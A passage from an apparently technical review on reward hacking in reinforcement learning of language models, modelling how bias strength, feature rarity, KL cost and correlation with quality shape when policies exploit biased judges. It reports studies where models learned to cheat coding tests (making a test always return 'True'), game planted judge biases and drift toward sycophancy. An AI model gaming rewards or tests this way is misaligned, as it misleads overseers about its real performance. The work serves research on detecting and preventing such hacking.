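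This comparison with CHERRL assumes groups of eight, a quality spread *s* of 0.2, and at most one response per group with the feature. It also assumes that the time to onset is inversely proportional to that response's advantage. The last three columns give the time to onset relative to its value at α = 0.3.

| α | Advantage | Predicted onset | Observed, lexical | Observed, format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
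| 0.3 | 1.18 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.69 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 1.0 | 2.26 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Some software computes the standard deviation by dividing by seven instead of eight, which changes the predictions to 0.71 and 0.54. Without normalization, the predictions would be 0.60 and 0.30, so the predictions with normalization fit the lexical runs much better.

The close fit is less impressive than it looks because it relies on assumed values for the group size and the quality spread, which Wang and colleagues don't report. The predictions would be 0.82 and 0.74 if *s* were 0.1, and 0.63 and 0.38 if it were 0.4. With groups of 16 and *s* at 0.2, they would be 0.66 and 0.44.

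A model in which every run has a fixed delay of 43 steps followed by a wait of 27/α steps also roughly fits the data. It gives onsets of 133, 97 and 70, against the observed 133, 91 and 70. The fixed delay could come from learning rate warmup, for example. Three runs are too few to distinguish the two explanations. Logging the standard deviation of rewards in each group would help, because if normalization is responsible, it should rise with α in the groups that contain the feature.

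Normalization could also explain why the bonus matters less after onset. Once half of a group has the feature, the formula predicts relative growth times of 1, 0.77 and 0.65 for the three bonuses, a narrower range than before onset. The measured times in the lexical runs were 1, 0.62 and 0.69. But normalization can't explain the format runs, where the bonus didn't affect growth.

As a policy improves, its answers to a prompt may become more alike in quality. This lowers *s*, so the same bonus produces a larger advantage. With α at 0.5, a fall in *s* from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the advantage from 1.69 to 2.26, the same increase as doubling the bonus. If all eight clean scores are equal, even a bonus of 0.001 produces the maximum advantage of 2.65. A bias that looks negligible on the reward scale can therefore control the update when the judge would otherwise score the answers equally.

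### How much true reward a bonus can cost

A larger bonus has a diminishing effect on speed, but it raises the limit on how much damage the bias can do. Consider two policies, A and B, and suppose that A's average proxy reward is at least as high as B's. The proxy reward is the true reward plus α times the share of responses with the feature, so

true(A) + α × share(A) ≥ true(B) + α × share(B)

Rearranging gives

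true(B) − true(A) ≤ α × [share(A) − share(B)] ≤ α

The last step holds because two shares can differ by at most 1. The policy with the highest possible proxy reward therefore has a true reward at most α below the highest possible true reward. With a KL penalty, the same argument limits the loss when it is measured in true reward minus the penalty.

The result also applies to unfinished training. If B is the starting policy and the proxy reward has risen since then, the true reward has fallen by at most α times the increase in the feature's share. For example, if the bonus is 0.5 and the feature's share has grown from 10% to 30% of responses, the true reward has fallen by at most 0.1.

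The actual loss may be much smaller. If the policy had to choose among the eight antibiotics answers as written, a bonus of 0.5 would give the fifth answer the highest proxy reward, and choosing it would lower quality by 0.4. But a policy that can write new answers could add "feel free to ask" to the fourth answer and get the bonus without losing any quality. The loss comes close to α only if producing the feature lowers the response's quality by nearly the full bonus.

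CHERRL trained all of the biased policies in its benchmark comparison with α at 0.5, which would allow a loss of up to 50 points on a 100-point scale. On HealthBench, the lexical bias lowered the score by 3.0 points relative to training without a planted bias, the tone bias by 4.2 and the self-praise bias by 11.3. The bound doesn't strictly apply to these scores because they come from a separate evaluation, but they suggest that the kind of feature can matter a good deal even when bias strength is the same.

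The bound depends on several assumptions that real training may not meet. It covers only the prompts and the score used in training. On WritingBench, a general writing test, the policy trained with self-praise on HealthBench scored 3.3, against 4.1 for the one trained without a bias, and the bound does not limit such losses. If the clean judge is itself biased, the bound limits the fall in the clean score but not the fall in real quality. It also gives no useful limit when the error is as large as the whole scale, as when a judge gives full marks to a worthless answer. If the judge does so only some of the time, its false-positive rate acts as the average bonus, a case covered in a later section on exposure.

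The proof also assumes that the error is added once per response. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, trained a policy to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and then subtracted 1 from the reward at every time step. After a million steps with this error, the true return had fallen from 3,193 to 1,862. A constant shift would cancel out in a GRPO group, but a Hopper episode ends when the robot falls over, so a policy can avoid further penalties by falling sooner. This probably explains at least part of the loss. When an error is added at every step, both its total and the damage it does can grow with the length of the episode.

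The bound does not cover errors introduced after the reward is computed. In a second experiment, the same researchers left the rewards correct but reversed the sign of each advantage with a fixed probability, using five seeds per setting. After a million steps at a reversal probability of 0.3, Hopper's return was 21% lower and that of Walker, a two-legged robot, was 15% higher. At 0.5 the returns were 84% and 44% lower, and at 0.7 both were 98% lower. This matches the earlier algebra for random noise, in which the average signal is zero at 0.5 and has the wrong sign above it. A planted bonus has no such threshold, because any positive bonus favors the feature on average if the feature is unrelated to quality.

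### Strength in learned reward models

In CHERRL, researchers set the bonus directly. Many developers instead train a reward model, which learns from pairs of responses labelled as better and worse and then scores new responses. A bias in the labels can become a bias in the scores, so the strength of the bias depends on what the reward model learns from its data.

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) measured how much biased data it takes to make a reward model favor formatting. They began with about 72,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and removed responses with bold text or lists. They then added a small number of pairs in which both responses had the same text but only the preferred one had the formatting. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 new pairs for each format, again differing only in formatting. An unbiased model should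 prefer the formatted version about half the time.

| Biased pairs added | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not given | 79.5% |

Roughly 500 biased pairs, or 0.70% of the data, were enough to produce a preference for bold about as consistent as that of GPT-4 Turbo, which chose the bold version 89.5% of the time without any planted data. The preference for lists appeared with the first 0.14% and grew slowly after that, while the preference for bold rose most between 0.35% and 0.70%. The share of biased data is therefore a poor predictor of how strong the resulting bias will be, even for two similar features.

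These percentages can't be converted into α because they measure how often the reward model favors the formatted version, not by how much. A model would show a 100% preference whether it scored every bold response 0.01 points higher or 2 points higher. To compare a learned bias with CHERRL's, researchers would need the average score difference within the pairs and the spread of scores among ordinary responses.

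Policies trained on these reward models also picked up the bias, and how much they picked up depended on the training method. The comparison used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy to favor the better response in each pair, with a reward model that had both biases. In offline DPO, the starting policy wrote all the responses in advance, while in iterative DPO the policy wrote new ones between rounds, so later pairs reflected what it had already learned. After one round on 20,000 prompts, the iterative policy used bold and lists about as much as the offline policy did after 60,000, and it later used them much more. The policy trained with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm that also learns from the policy's own new responses, ended up using more formatting than the offline DPO policy too. All of these policies were trained with the same reward model, so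 its bias alone did not determine how much formatting they learned.

*Behavioral Canaries* gives measurements at both stages. It describes a method for detecting whether a company has trained on users' private documents. An auditor adds a marker to some documents and gives favorable feedback when the model answers questions about them with an unusual string, such as a row of emojis. If the company trains on these exchanges, the model should become more likely to produce the string when the marker is present. In the main experiments, 1% of training examples contained the marker. The feedback bias was mild, changing the probability of a favorable rating by at most 0.1 from a base of 0.4 or 0.6.

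Chen and colleagues found that when the marker was present, the reward model scored responses containing the string 0.48 higher on one dataset and 0.53 higher on the other. In the trained policies, the marker raised the string's log-probability by only 0.08 and 0.12 nats, making the string about 8% and 13% more likely. They conclude that 17% to 23% of the reward model's bias reached the policy, and describe reinforcement learning as a lossy channel.

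That percentage divides nats by reward units, so it isn't a true fraction. The KL formula gives a better comparison. With β at 0.04, a reward difference of 0.48 would raise the log-probability by about 12 nats at the optimum, assuming the marker doesn't change the scores of ordinary responses. The policies moved 0.08 nats, less than 1% of that.

Chen and colleagues consider the loss consistent with the KL penalty, but their comparison of algorithms suggests that the penalty was not the main limit. They set β to 0.04 for GRPO and 0.01 for PPO, so PPO's optimum is about four times as far from the reference policy. If the penalty had been the main limit, PPO should have produced a much larger shift than GRPO. Its shift was slightly smaller, and the difference was not statistically significant. The two algorithms also differ in other ways, including the learning rate, so the comparison doesn't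 isolate the effect of β.

A more likely explanation is that training stopped long before the policies reached the optimum. Each policy made a single pass through the data, and 99% of the examples gave it no incentive to learn the string. The shift was also weaker when the marker appeared in only 0.5% of examples, and close to zero at 0.1%.

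## Feature cost

With a bonus of 0.5, CHERRL's tone bias led to reward hacking by step 68 on HealthBench but never on VerInstruct. Both runs used the same starting policy, judge model and rewarded feature (blessing phrases), so the raw size of the bonus can't explain the difference. The feature cost may have differed between the two datasets.

Feature cost can be high in four ways. The policy may rarely show the feature before training (low starting propensity), or may fail to produce it even when asked (production difficulty). Making the feature common may take the policy far from where it started (KL cost), or may make the responses worse (quality given up). The same feature can have a low cost in one way and a high cost in another. For example, a stock phrase such as "feel free" is easy to write, but if the policy almost never writes it, the bonus has almost nothing to reinforce.

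### Features that rarely appear

Lyu and colleagues found that their starting policy hardly ever answered a maths problem with a lone opening brace, though that is about the easiest answer a language model could give. They sampled eight answers to each of 21,845 problems, and only 19 of the 174,760 answers belonged to any of the 14 kinds of worthless answer they were tracking. At that rate, training with 256 responses per step would produce one such answer about every 36 steps. In three runs against their most vulnerable judge, without fine-tuning to make these answers more common, the policy exploited none of the 14 kinds in 300 steps.

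Wang and colleagues also use rarity to explain the lack of hacking in the two CHERRL settings where it did not occur. A polite closing is unusual in a reply to a VerInstruct instruction, and a rigid layout is unusual in an answer to a medical question. They expect the policy would find both features with much longer training.

The two-option model makes this plausible. If blessing phrases were ten times rarer on VerInstruct than on HealthBench, and nothing else differed, the onset of hacking under the plain policy gradient would move from step 68 to about step 680. CHERRL's lexical run on VerInstruct ended at step 631, so a tenfold difference could delay onset past the end of a run of similar length.

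Rarity is only a hypothesis, because the researchers don't report how often the starting policy produced either feature. Lost quality would also explain the result. For example, a blessing at the end of a VerInstruct reply could break a word limit or a required ending, and the resulting drop in the clean score could cancel the bonus. Counting blessing phrases in a few thousand responses from the starting policy would help separate the two explanations.

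*Countdown-Code* provides stronger evidence that starting propensity matters, because the researchers changed it on purpose. Only two of eight models learned to cheat when they applied reinforcement learning directly. They then fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. These were all the solutions that had passed the test, and about 1.2% of them (some 190) had passed by cheating.

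The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began, but several learned to cheat within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of problems in the final evaluation. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions and repeated the training, its cheating stayed near zero and it solved about 78% of problems honestly. The cheating examples therefore caused the change, not fine-tuning in general. They probably had little effect on production difficulty, since making a test always return "True" takes one line of code. Instead, they probably made the policy more likely to try it.

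Another experiment used fine-tuning sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20% were cheating solutions. In all three small models tested, cheating rose most slowly with the 5% set. Llama-3.2-3B reached a cheating rate of about 80% with every set. Surprisingly, the same model had stayed below 20% after fine-tuning on the larger dataset, even though that dataset contained more cheating examples (about 190, compared with 100 in the 5% set). The share of cheating examples seems to have mattered more than their number.

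For the other two models, a lower share also meant a lower final level. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the 5% set, but reached 45 to 52% with the larger shares. In the two-option model, by contrast, a rare feature still takes over, but later. One possible reason for the difference is that these policies became better at solving the problems honestly, so cheating gave them less of an advantage. Llama-3.1-8B didn't learn to cheat even after fine-tuning on the larger dataset, so a few examples aren't always enough.

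### Features that are hard to produce

Wang and colleagues measured production difficulty by asking Qwen3-4B to produce each feature in 300 trials and having the matching biased judge check the results. The table compares the model's success with post-onset growth, measured as the number of steps between the earliest and latest onset dates across their thresholds. A small number means the feature spread quickly.

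| Bias | Success when asked | Steps on VerInstruct | Steps on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 100% | 46 | 4 |
| Tone | 98.7% | no hacking | 11 |
| Self-praise | 95% | 14 | 6 |
| Format | 66% | 142 | no hacking |

The format feature was the hardest to produce and by far the slowest to spread. Wang and colleagues conclude that the policy's ability to produce a feature limits how fast it can exploit the bias. They reason that a four-billion-parameter model can already write a stock phrase but has to learn to produce a strict three-part structure reliably.

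That conclusion rests on one slow run with one type of bias. Among the other features, those that were harder to produce weren't consistently exploited more slowly. The policy never failed to produce the lexical feature, but on VerInstruct its exploitation took 46 steps to pass through the thresholds, compared with 14 for self-praise. The researchers attribute the 46 steps to the rewarded words already appearing at a low level before the hacking became stable.

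The measured difficulty also looks too small to explain the delay. If a third of attempts at the layout fail, the average bonus per attempt falls from 0.5 to 0.33, which would make growth about 1.5 times slower in the two-option model. The actual difference was about 25-fold. The log-odds of the format feature rose by about 0.004 per step between 20 and 30% prevalence, compared with about 0.1 per step for the lexical feature on HealthBench between 20 and 40%, although the two runs used different datasets and the researchers smoothed the format curve more heavily. Changing the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 also had no effect on the format feature's growth, so losing a third of the bonus shouldn't have had much effect either.

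The policy had not reached the limit of its ability. It could produce the layout in 66% of responses when asked, but the layout's prevalence was already growing slowly when it reached 20 to 30%.

The explanation could still be right if the layout is harder to produce during training than the test suggests. In the test, the prompt asking for three parts stays in context throughout the response. During training, the policy has to start the layout without being prompted and keep to it while also meeting the constraints of the task. A larger policy would be a useful test. If it produced the layout almost every time when prompted, but the feature still spread slowly, the difficulty of producing the layout could not be the main cause.

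*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta et al., 2026) varied the difficulty of a hack directly, but it tested already trained models and did no further training. The models played text games with access to a file system in which the researchers had planted the solution. At the easiest of six levels, the prompt told the model where the file was. At the hardest, the file was encrypted and the key was in a separate directory. Models cheated less as the hack became harder. This supports the idea that difficulty discourages hacking, but the harder levels also made the solution harder to find, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of how hard the hack is to produce.

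### Features far from the starting policy

For a feature that a response either has or lacks, the KL cost depends on its share before training, *p*, and after training, *q*:

KL cost = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

This is the minimum cost, which applies if nothing else about the responses changes. The penalties in the table again use a β of 0.04.

| Starting share | KL cost of reaching 90% | Penalty |
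|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8 nats | 0.03 |
| 10% | 1.8 nats | 0.07 |
| 1% | 3.8 nats | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 5.9 nats | 0.24 |
| 1 in a million | 12.1 nats | 0.48 |

If the feature is rare at the start, a bonus of 0.5 adds about 0.45 to the average reward by the time 90% of responses have the feature. That is enough to offset the penalty in every row except the last.

The KL penalty for adopting a feature grows only with the logarithm of the feature's rarity, much more slowly than the time the policy takes to adopt it. Reducing the starting share from 1% to 0.1% adds 2.1 nats of KL divergence, which lowers reward by 0.08. A KL penalty of this size would therefore do little to stop the policy from eventually adopting a rare feature, though the feature's rarity might prevent this in a short run.

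The marginal cost of a feature rises as the feature spreads. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimal policy by setting the derivative of reward minus penalty to zero. For a yes/no feature, the penalty's part of that derivative is β times the rise in log-odds so far, and the feature keeps spreading only while the bonus exceeds this marginal cost. With β at 0.04 and a starting share of 1%, the marginal cost is zero at the start, 0.18 when half of responses have the feature, and 0.37 at 99%.

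KL cost may matter even in training recipes without a KL penalty. *RL's Razor* (2025) argues that, with binary rewards, policy gradient methods converge to the optimal policy closest in KL divergence to the starting one, among those the model can represent. If two exploits earned the same reward, training would then tend towards the one that required less change. This is a tendency at most, because CHERRL's rewards aren't binary and chance in the early samples can also decide between equally rewarded options.

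Features such as length have no yes/no threshold. Suppose the lengths of a policy's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and training raises the average by Δ words without changing the spread. At a given length *x*, the logarithm of the new probability density divided by the old one is

[2Δ(*x* − old mean) − Δ²] / 2σ²

After training, *x* is on average Δ above the old mean. Substituting Δ for the difference gives

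KL cost = Δ² / 2σ²

If σ is 100 words, making answers 100 words longer on average costs 0.5 nats. If σ is 30 words, the same change costs 5.6 nats. Small changes cost very little. Adding 10 words on average costs 0.005 nats when σ is 100 words and 0.06 nats when σ is 30 words.

The spread also determines how far a biased judge can push the policy. If each extra word earns a bonus of *k*, the optimal increase in average length is *k*σ²/β. With a bonus of 0.001 per word and β at 0.04, the average answer would grow by 250 words if σ were 100, but by only about 23 if it were 30. A feature that already varies widely is thus easier to exaggerate. Training can also reinforce longer answers from the first step, without waiting for a rare first example, because answers in almost every group already differ in length. The same pattern holds for yes/no features, whose variance *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.01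 at a 1% share and 0.21 at a 30% share.

### Features that make responses worse

The policy gains from a feature only if the bonus is larger than the resulting loss in clean score. If adding a three-part layout lowers the clean score by 0.3 because it crowds out useful content, a bonus of 0.5 leaves a net gain of only 0.2, and the wait in the two-option model becomes two and a half times as long. If the layout lowers the clean score by 0.6, the net change is negative and training discourages the layout.

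Economists use a similar model for paid work. According to *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* that workers shift effort towards what their employer can measure, and Baker (1992) formalized how imperfect measures distort effort. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) notes that in such models effort on one task can make effort on another more costly, much as a rigid layout can make it harder to give a complete answer.

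In CHERRL, self-praise had the largest loss of quality and the latest onset on both datasets. This fits the idea that lost quality reduces the net bonus and delays onset.

The other VerInstruct runs fit less well. The lexical and format biases each lowered the IFBench score by 6.0 points, but onset came at step 116 for one and step 301 for the other. These scores also come from the end of training, when the feature had already spread, so they don't show how much quality a single early response lost by including it. A more direct measurement would be to take early responses that contain the feature, remove it, and have the clean judge score both versions.

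The measured cost of a feature depends on the evaluator. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of responses, the policy trained with self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, while the policy trained without a bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the evaluator favored some of the behaviors that the planted bias rewarded. An evaluator with that preference would make a feature with a high cost appear to have none.

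### When honest reward is hard to earn

A hack's advantage over honest attempts also depends on how hard the task is. CATCH (2026), which shares some authors with CHERRL, studies this with a testbed of coding tasks that have planted loopholes. According to Lyu and colleagues, it shows that both the starting propensity to hack and the difficulty of earning reward affect when hacking emerges.

Suppose a rare hack always earns a reward of 1 and honest attempts succeed 20% of the time. The hack then earns 0.8 more than the average response. If honest attempts succeed 49% of the time, the hack earns only 0.51 more and takes about 57% longer to spread. Group normalization strengthens this effect, because a rewarded response gets a larger advantage when few others in its group succeed.

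*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared coding datasets with these two starting success rates. On the easier dataset, 60% of runs ended in hacking, compared with 100% on the harder one, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the easy runs to 800 steps changed little, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some hacking as well as delaying it.

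The order of the problems may also matter. Deng and colleagues found that training on easy coding problems first made hacking start earlier than many other orders did. They suggest that this leaves the hard problems until after the policy has found a hack, and correct solutions to those problems are too rare to compete with it much. This is compatible with the benefit of an easier dataset, because putting easy problems first doesn't make the later ones easier.

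Difficulty has a similar effect on models that have finished training. Roth and colleagues tested five models on three puzzles at five levels of difficulty. They made the puzzles harder by, for example, allowing fewer guesses in Wordle or adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi, and in most cases the models cheated more. Similarly, o4-mini, which generated the solutions used in *Countdown-Code*, sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a correct answer. A dataset of hard problems can therefore raise the risk of cheating both by adding cheating examples to the fine-tuning data and by making reward for honest solutions scarce during reinforcement learning.

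## Correlation with true quality and the shape of the overoptimization curve

Suppose the policy in the antibiotics example uses "feel free to ask" mostly in answers that also list the signs that should send the parent to a doctor. The judge would then score answers with the phrase higher on average even without a planted bias, and training would slowly make the phrase more common. If these answers score 0.1 higher for their content, a planted bonus of 0.5 raises their lead to 0.6. In the two-option model, onset then comes about 17% earlier than for a phrase with the same bonus but no relation to quality.

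The same correlation makes the early stage of hacking hard to detect. At first the policy mainly shifts probability among the kinds of answers it already writes, so as more answers include the phrase, more also include warning signs. The proxy reward and the true reward both rise, and a doctor who checked a sample would find that the answers had improved. Once the policy has learned to attach the phrase to any answer, it can get the bonus without the content that used to come with the phrase. From then on, using the phrase more often doesn't raise the true reward and may lower it.

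### The Price equation

The Price equation makes this precise. Let *s* be 1 for a response with the feature and 0 for a response without it, so that the average of *s* is the feature's share. A training update multiplies the probability of each response by some factor ω. The new probabilities must still add up to one, so the average of ω over the old policy's responses is exactly 1. The new share is the old policy's average of ω × *s*, which gives

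change in share = mean(ω*s*) − mean(*s*) = mean(ω*s*) − mean(ω) × mean(*s*) = Cov(ω, *s*)

For example, suppose 20% of responses have the feature, and an update makes these 1.2 times as likely and the others 0.95 times as likely. The share with the feature rises to 24%. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (1.2 − 0.95) = 0.04, which equals the four-point rise.

Reward affects the formula only through ω, which training raises for high-reward responses, so a feature that tends to appear in those responses spreads whether or not anyone meant to reward it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* calls such features hitchhikers. Price's full equation has a second term for traits that change between generations. That term is zero here because whether a given response contains "feel free" doesn't depend on which version of the policy wrote it.

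To compute ω, researchers need the policy after the update as well as before it. The equation therefore accounts for a change that has already happened. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a version that needs only the starting policy and the reward *r*. If training with a KL penalty runs to its optimum, then

final share − starting share = Cov(*s*, e^(*r*/β)) / mean(e^(*r*/β))

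where both quantities come from the starting policy's responses. When β is large, so that training changes the policy little, this is roughly *p*(1 − *p*)/β times the difference in average reward between responses with and without the feature.

Shapira and colleagues tested the sign of that difference on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then drew *N* ordinary responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score (best-of-*N* sampling). As *N* grew, agreement became more common on the questions where it had scored higher and less common on the others.

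The average difference can still mislead when optimization is strong, because e^(*r*/β) gives most weight to the best responses. Suppose 90% of responses with a feature score 0.3 and the other 10% score 1.0, while every response without it scores 0.5. Responses with the feature are worse on average, at 0.37. Training makes the feature rarer when β is 1, but multiplies its odds by about 15 when β is 0.1, because the few responses that score 1.0 then get most of the weight. A correlation measured early in training can therefore have the wrong sign for predicting whether the feature will be more or less common at the end.

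### Hints that are right half the time

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tests the equation on a language model with a correct reward, so any unwanted trait can spread only through correlation. It trains Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on four-option multiple-choice arithmetic and rewards only correct answers. Except in a control condition, each prompt includes a hint that another person suggested one of the options. The hint is right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% of the time, depending on the training condition.

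To measure how much the model relied on hints, the researchers gave it 512 questions, each with two different wrong hints. They compared how often it chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested that answer and when the hint suggested another. After 100 updates, models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. For models trained without hints, or with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, changing the hint had almost no effect. The covariances summed over all updates came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

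The dividing line makes sense because a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, and copying a hint that is right half the time doubles that. Such a small model also presumably learned to copy more easily than to multiply. An evaluation with the same mix of hints would not reveal the problem, because a model that always copies scores 90% if the hints are right 90% of the time. Only questions with wrong hints show that it has stopped doing the arithmetic.

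The researchers also trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school maths problems for 20 updates and tracked 15 of its internal features: the five with the strongest positive correlation with reward at the start, the five with the strongest negative correlation, and five with almost none. The first five generally became more active, the second five became less active, and the last five stayed close to their starting levels. These changes levelled off after three to five updates, while accuracy kept improving. The initial correlation predicted the direction of each feature's change well but its size poorly.

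### Odds ratios in CHERRL

Wang and colleagues argue that correlation with quality explains why CHERRL's onsets differ so much. They counted a response as successful if its clean score was above 0.5. Using the first 60 steps of each run, before any hacking, they divided the odds of finding the feature in a successful response by the odds in an unsuccessful one. An odds ratio above 1 means that the feature is more common in successful responses. The third column gives the success rate that each ratio implies for responses with the feature if half of those without it succeed.

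| Run | Odds ratio | Implied success rate with the feature | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 35% | 478 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 46% | 301 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 1.09 | 52% | 116 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 36% | 460 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 0.91 | 48% | 91 |
| HealthBench, tone | 1.02 | 50% | 68 |

On both datasets, hacking started later for features with lower odds ratios. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature with a high ratio along with the successful behavior it accompanies, while a feature with a low ratio has to compete with that behavior. A random order would fit this pattern perfectly on both datasets one time in 36. But the two self-praise runs aren't really independent, and they account for most of the pattern. No ratio is far above 1, so the table is mainly evidence that a negative correlation delays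 hacking and provides little evidence about the effect of a strong positive one.

The six runs probably also differed in starting propensity, and some arithmetic suggests that this delayed onset in some of them. If clean scores are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.2, an odds ratio of 0.53 means that responses with self-praise score about 0.08 lower, which reduces a bonus of 0.5 to 0.42. A ratio of 1.09 raises the bonus to 0.51. In the two-option model, that difference would make onset about 20% later, but the actual onset was four times as late. A fourfold difference in starting propensity would be enough to explain that under the plain policy gradient, without any correlation.

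Early hacking might also raise the odds ratio, reversing cause and effect. For example, 1% of responses might have the feature and 40% succeed over the first 30 steps, then 5% have it and 50% succeed over the next 30. Even if the feature is unrelated to success within each half, pooling the halves gives an odds ratio of about 1.15 because both rates rose. In the tone run, onset came eight steps after the measurement ended, so the feature may well have been spreading during the measurement.

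Wang and colleagues report that the relationship held when they changed the bonus, but they tested this in only two settings. With every bonus, the lexical bias on HealthBench (odds ratio 0.91) reached onset well before the format bias on VerInstruct (0.86). With the default bonus, the lexical bias reached onset three times as fast, which a difference of 0.05 in the odds ratio can hardly explain. A better test would hold the feature and its starting propensity fixed and change only the correlation.

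### Making the biased answers better

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) came close to that test. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", it wrote good responses containing the word "AI" about as often as poor responses without it. They then trained a reward model on GPT-4.1's rankings of the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness.

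Best-of-16 sampling with this reward model raised the share of responses containing "AI" from 20% to 60%. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a policy whose "AI" responses were only slightly better than its other responses, and the share rose from 11% to 33%. When the two kinds of response were about equally good, the share didn't rise. The first two policies started at different rates, so the comparison is inexact, but the share tripled in both, which means a small difference in quality had nearly as much effect as a large one. Hahm and colleagues point out that a pairwise comparison records only which response is better, not why or by how much, so even a slight advantage produces a consistent preference.

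When two responses had similar content, the GPT-4.1 judge preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. Yet in 41% of the training pairs, the preferred response contained the word and the rejected one didn't, while the reverse was true of only 0.12%. A survey of human raters produced a similar imbalance. The reward model learned to reward the word itself from this correlation in the policy's responses, and it preferred the version with "AI" in 76.9% of matched pairs.

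Two mechanisms were therefore at work, and further experiments separated them. Hahm and colleagues first used four outside reward models that scored responses without the word higher. Best-of-*N* sampling still made the word more common, purely through hitchhiking, because the better responses tended to contain it. They then used the biased preference data to train two ordinary models, in which the word had no link to quality. The learned bonus raised the word's share from 10.0% to 21.4% in one model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other.

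Quality rose with the bias throughout. As reinforcement learning with PPO raised the share of "AI" responses to 100%, GPT-4.1 increasingly preferred the trained policy's responses to the original's. Methods meant to make reward models more robust couldn't limit the bias without also limiting the gain in quality. With one method, the share still reached 100%, and the trained policy won over 90% of comparisons with the original. Two others held the share to 59% and 67%, but their policies won only 64% and 70% of comparisons. When a feature and quality almost always appear together, the scores contain little information for telling them apart.

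### Positive correlation doesn't prevent hacking

Pan and colleagues found reward hacking in their traffic simulations and other environments even where the proxy and true rewards were clearly positively correlated. They computed the correlation from 30 runs of each policy, for a policy from the first 1% of training and for the one with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower for the trained policies than for the early ones, but usually still high. Very highly correlated pairs of rewards showed no hacking, and negatively correlated pairs showed the most.

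This is puzzling at first, because the Price equation also applies to the true reward, whose average changes by its covariance with ω. If training favors responses with a high proxy reward, and those also have a high true reward, the true reward should go up. One likely explanation is that the 30 runs differed in things the policy can't control. On a quiet road, cars drive faster and commutes are shorter whatever the policy does, which produces a positive correlation across runs. Training, however, compares the actions available on the same road. GRPO likewise compares responses only within a group. A correlation computed across prompts can be high even if the judge scores the worse answer higher on every prompt.

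The correlation can also change as the policy does. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward on the behavior of some base policy, such as typical human driving. It defines reward hacking as optimizing a proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. All five of the paper's environments met both conditions. In the insulin simulation, the true reward fell from −72.6 to −599 (in thousands), and in a language model trained on a learned reward it fell from 16.4 to 9.2. The trained policies had moved to behavior that the base policy almost never showed, such as cars waiting indefinitely on the ramp, and the correlation no longer held for that behavior.

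### A Gaussian model

A simple model connects correlation with bias strength and feature cost. Each response has a quality *q* and an amount *f* of the biased feature, measured from the starting average, and the judge's score is

proxy = *q* + α*f*

Suppose *q* and *f* are normally distributed under the starting policy, with standard deviations σq and σf and correlation ρ. This assumption suits a feature that varies by degree, such as length, better than one that is either present or absent, such as a stock phrase.

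Raising the average of a normal variable by Δ costs Δ²/2σ² nats, by the formula used earlier for length. With a given KL divergence, the most that training can raise the proxy is therefore its standard deviation times √(2KL). Quality rises along with the proxy, in proportion to their correlation:

gain in quality = corr(*q*, proxy) × σq × √(2KL)

If the feature is unrelated to quality and both have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between the biased reward and true quality is 1/√(1 + α²). At 8 nats, quality rises by 4 without a bias, by 2.8 with α at 1, and by 1.8 with α at 2. Quality rises more slowly with a bias because part of the optimization goes into increasing the feature, but it keeps rising as long as the feature does no harm.

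For a reversal, the feature has to do damage that the judge misses. Answers a little longer than usual may be harmless while very long ones are tiresome, so let the true reward be *q* − *kf*², where the proxy ignores the second term. Training shifts the average of *f* in proportion to *d* = √KL, so the damage grows with *d*²:

gain in true reward = *ad* − *bd*²

Here *a* is √2 × corr(*q*, proxy) × σq, and *b* is 2*k* × [corr(*f*, proxy) × σf]². The true reward peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to its starting value at twice that *d*, where the KL divergence is four times as large.

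In the table, *k* is 0.1 and σq is 1. The fourth column gives the correlation between the proxy and the true reward before training.

| α | σf | ρ | Initial correlation | Peak (nats) | Gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 25 | 2.5 |
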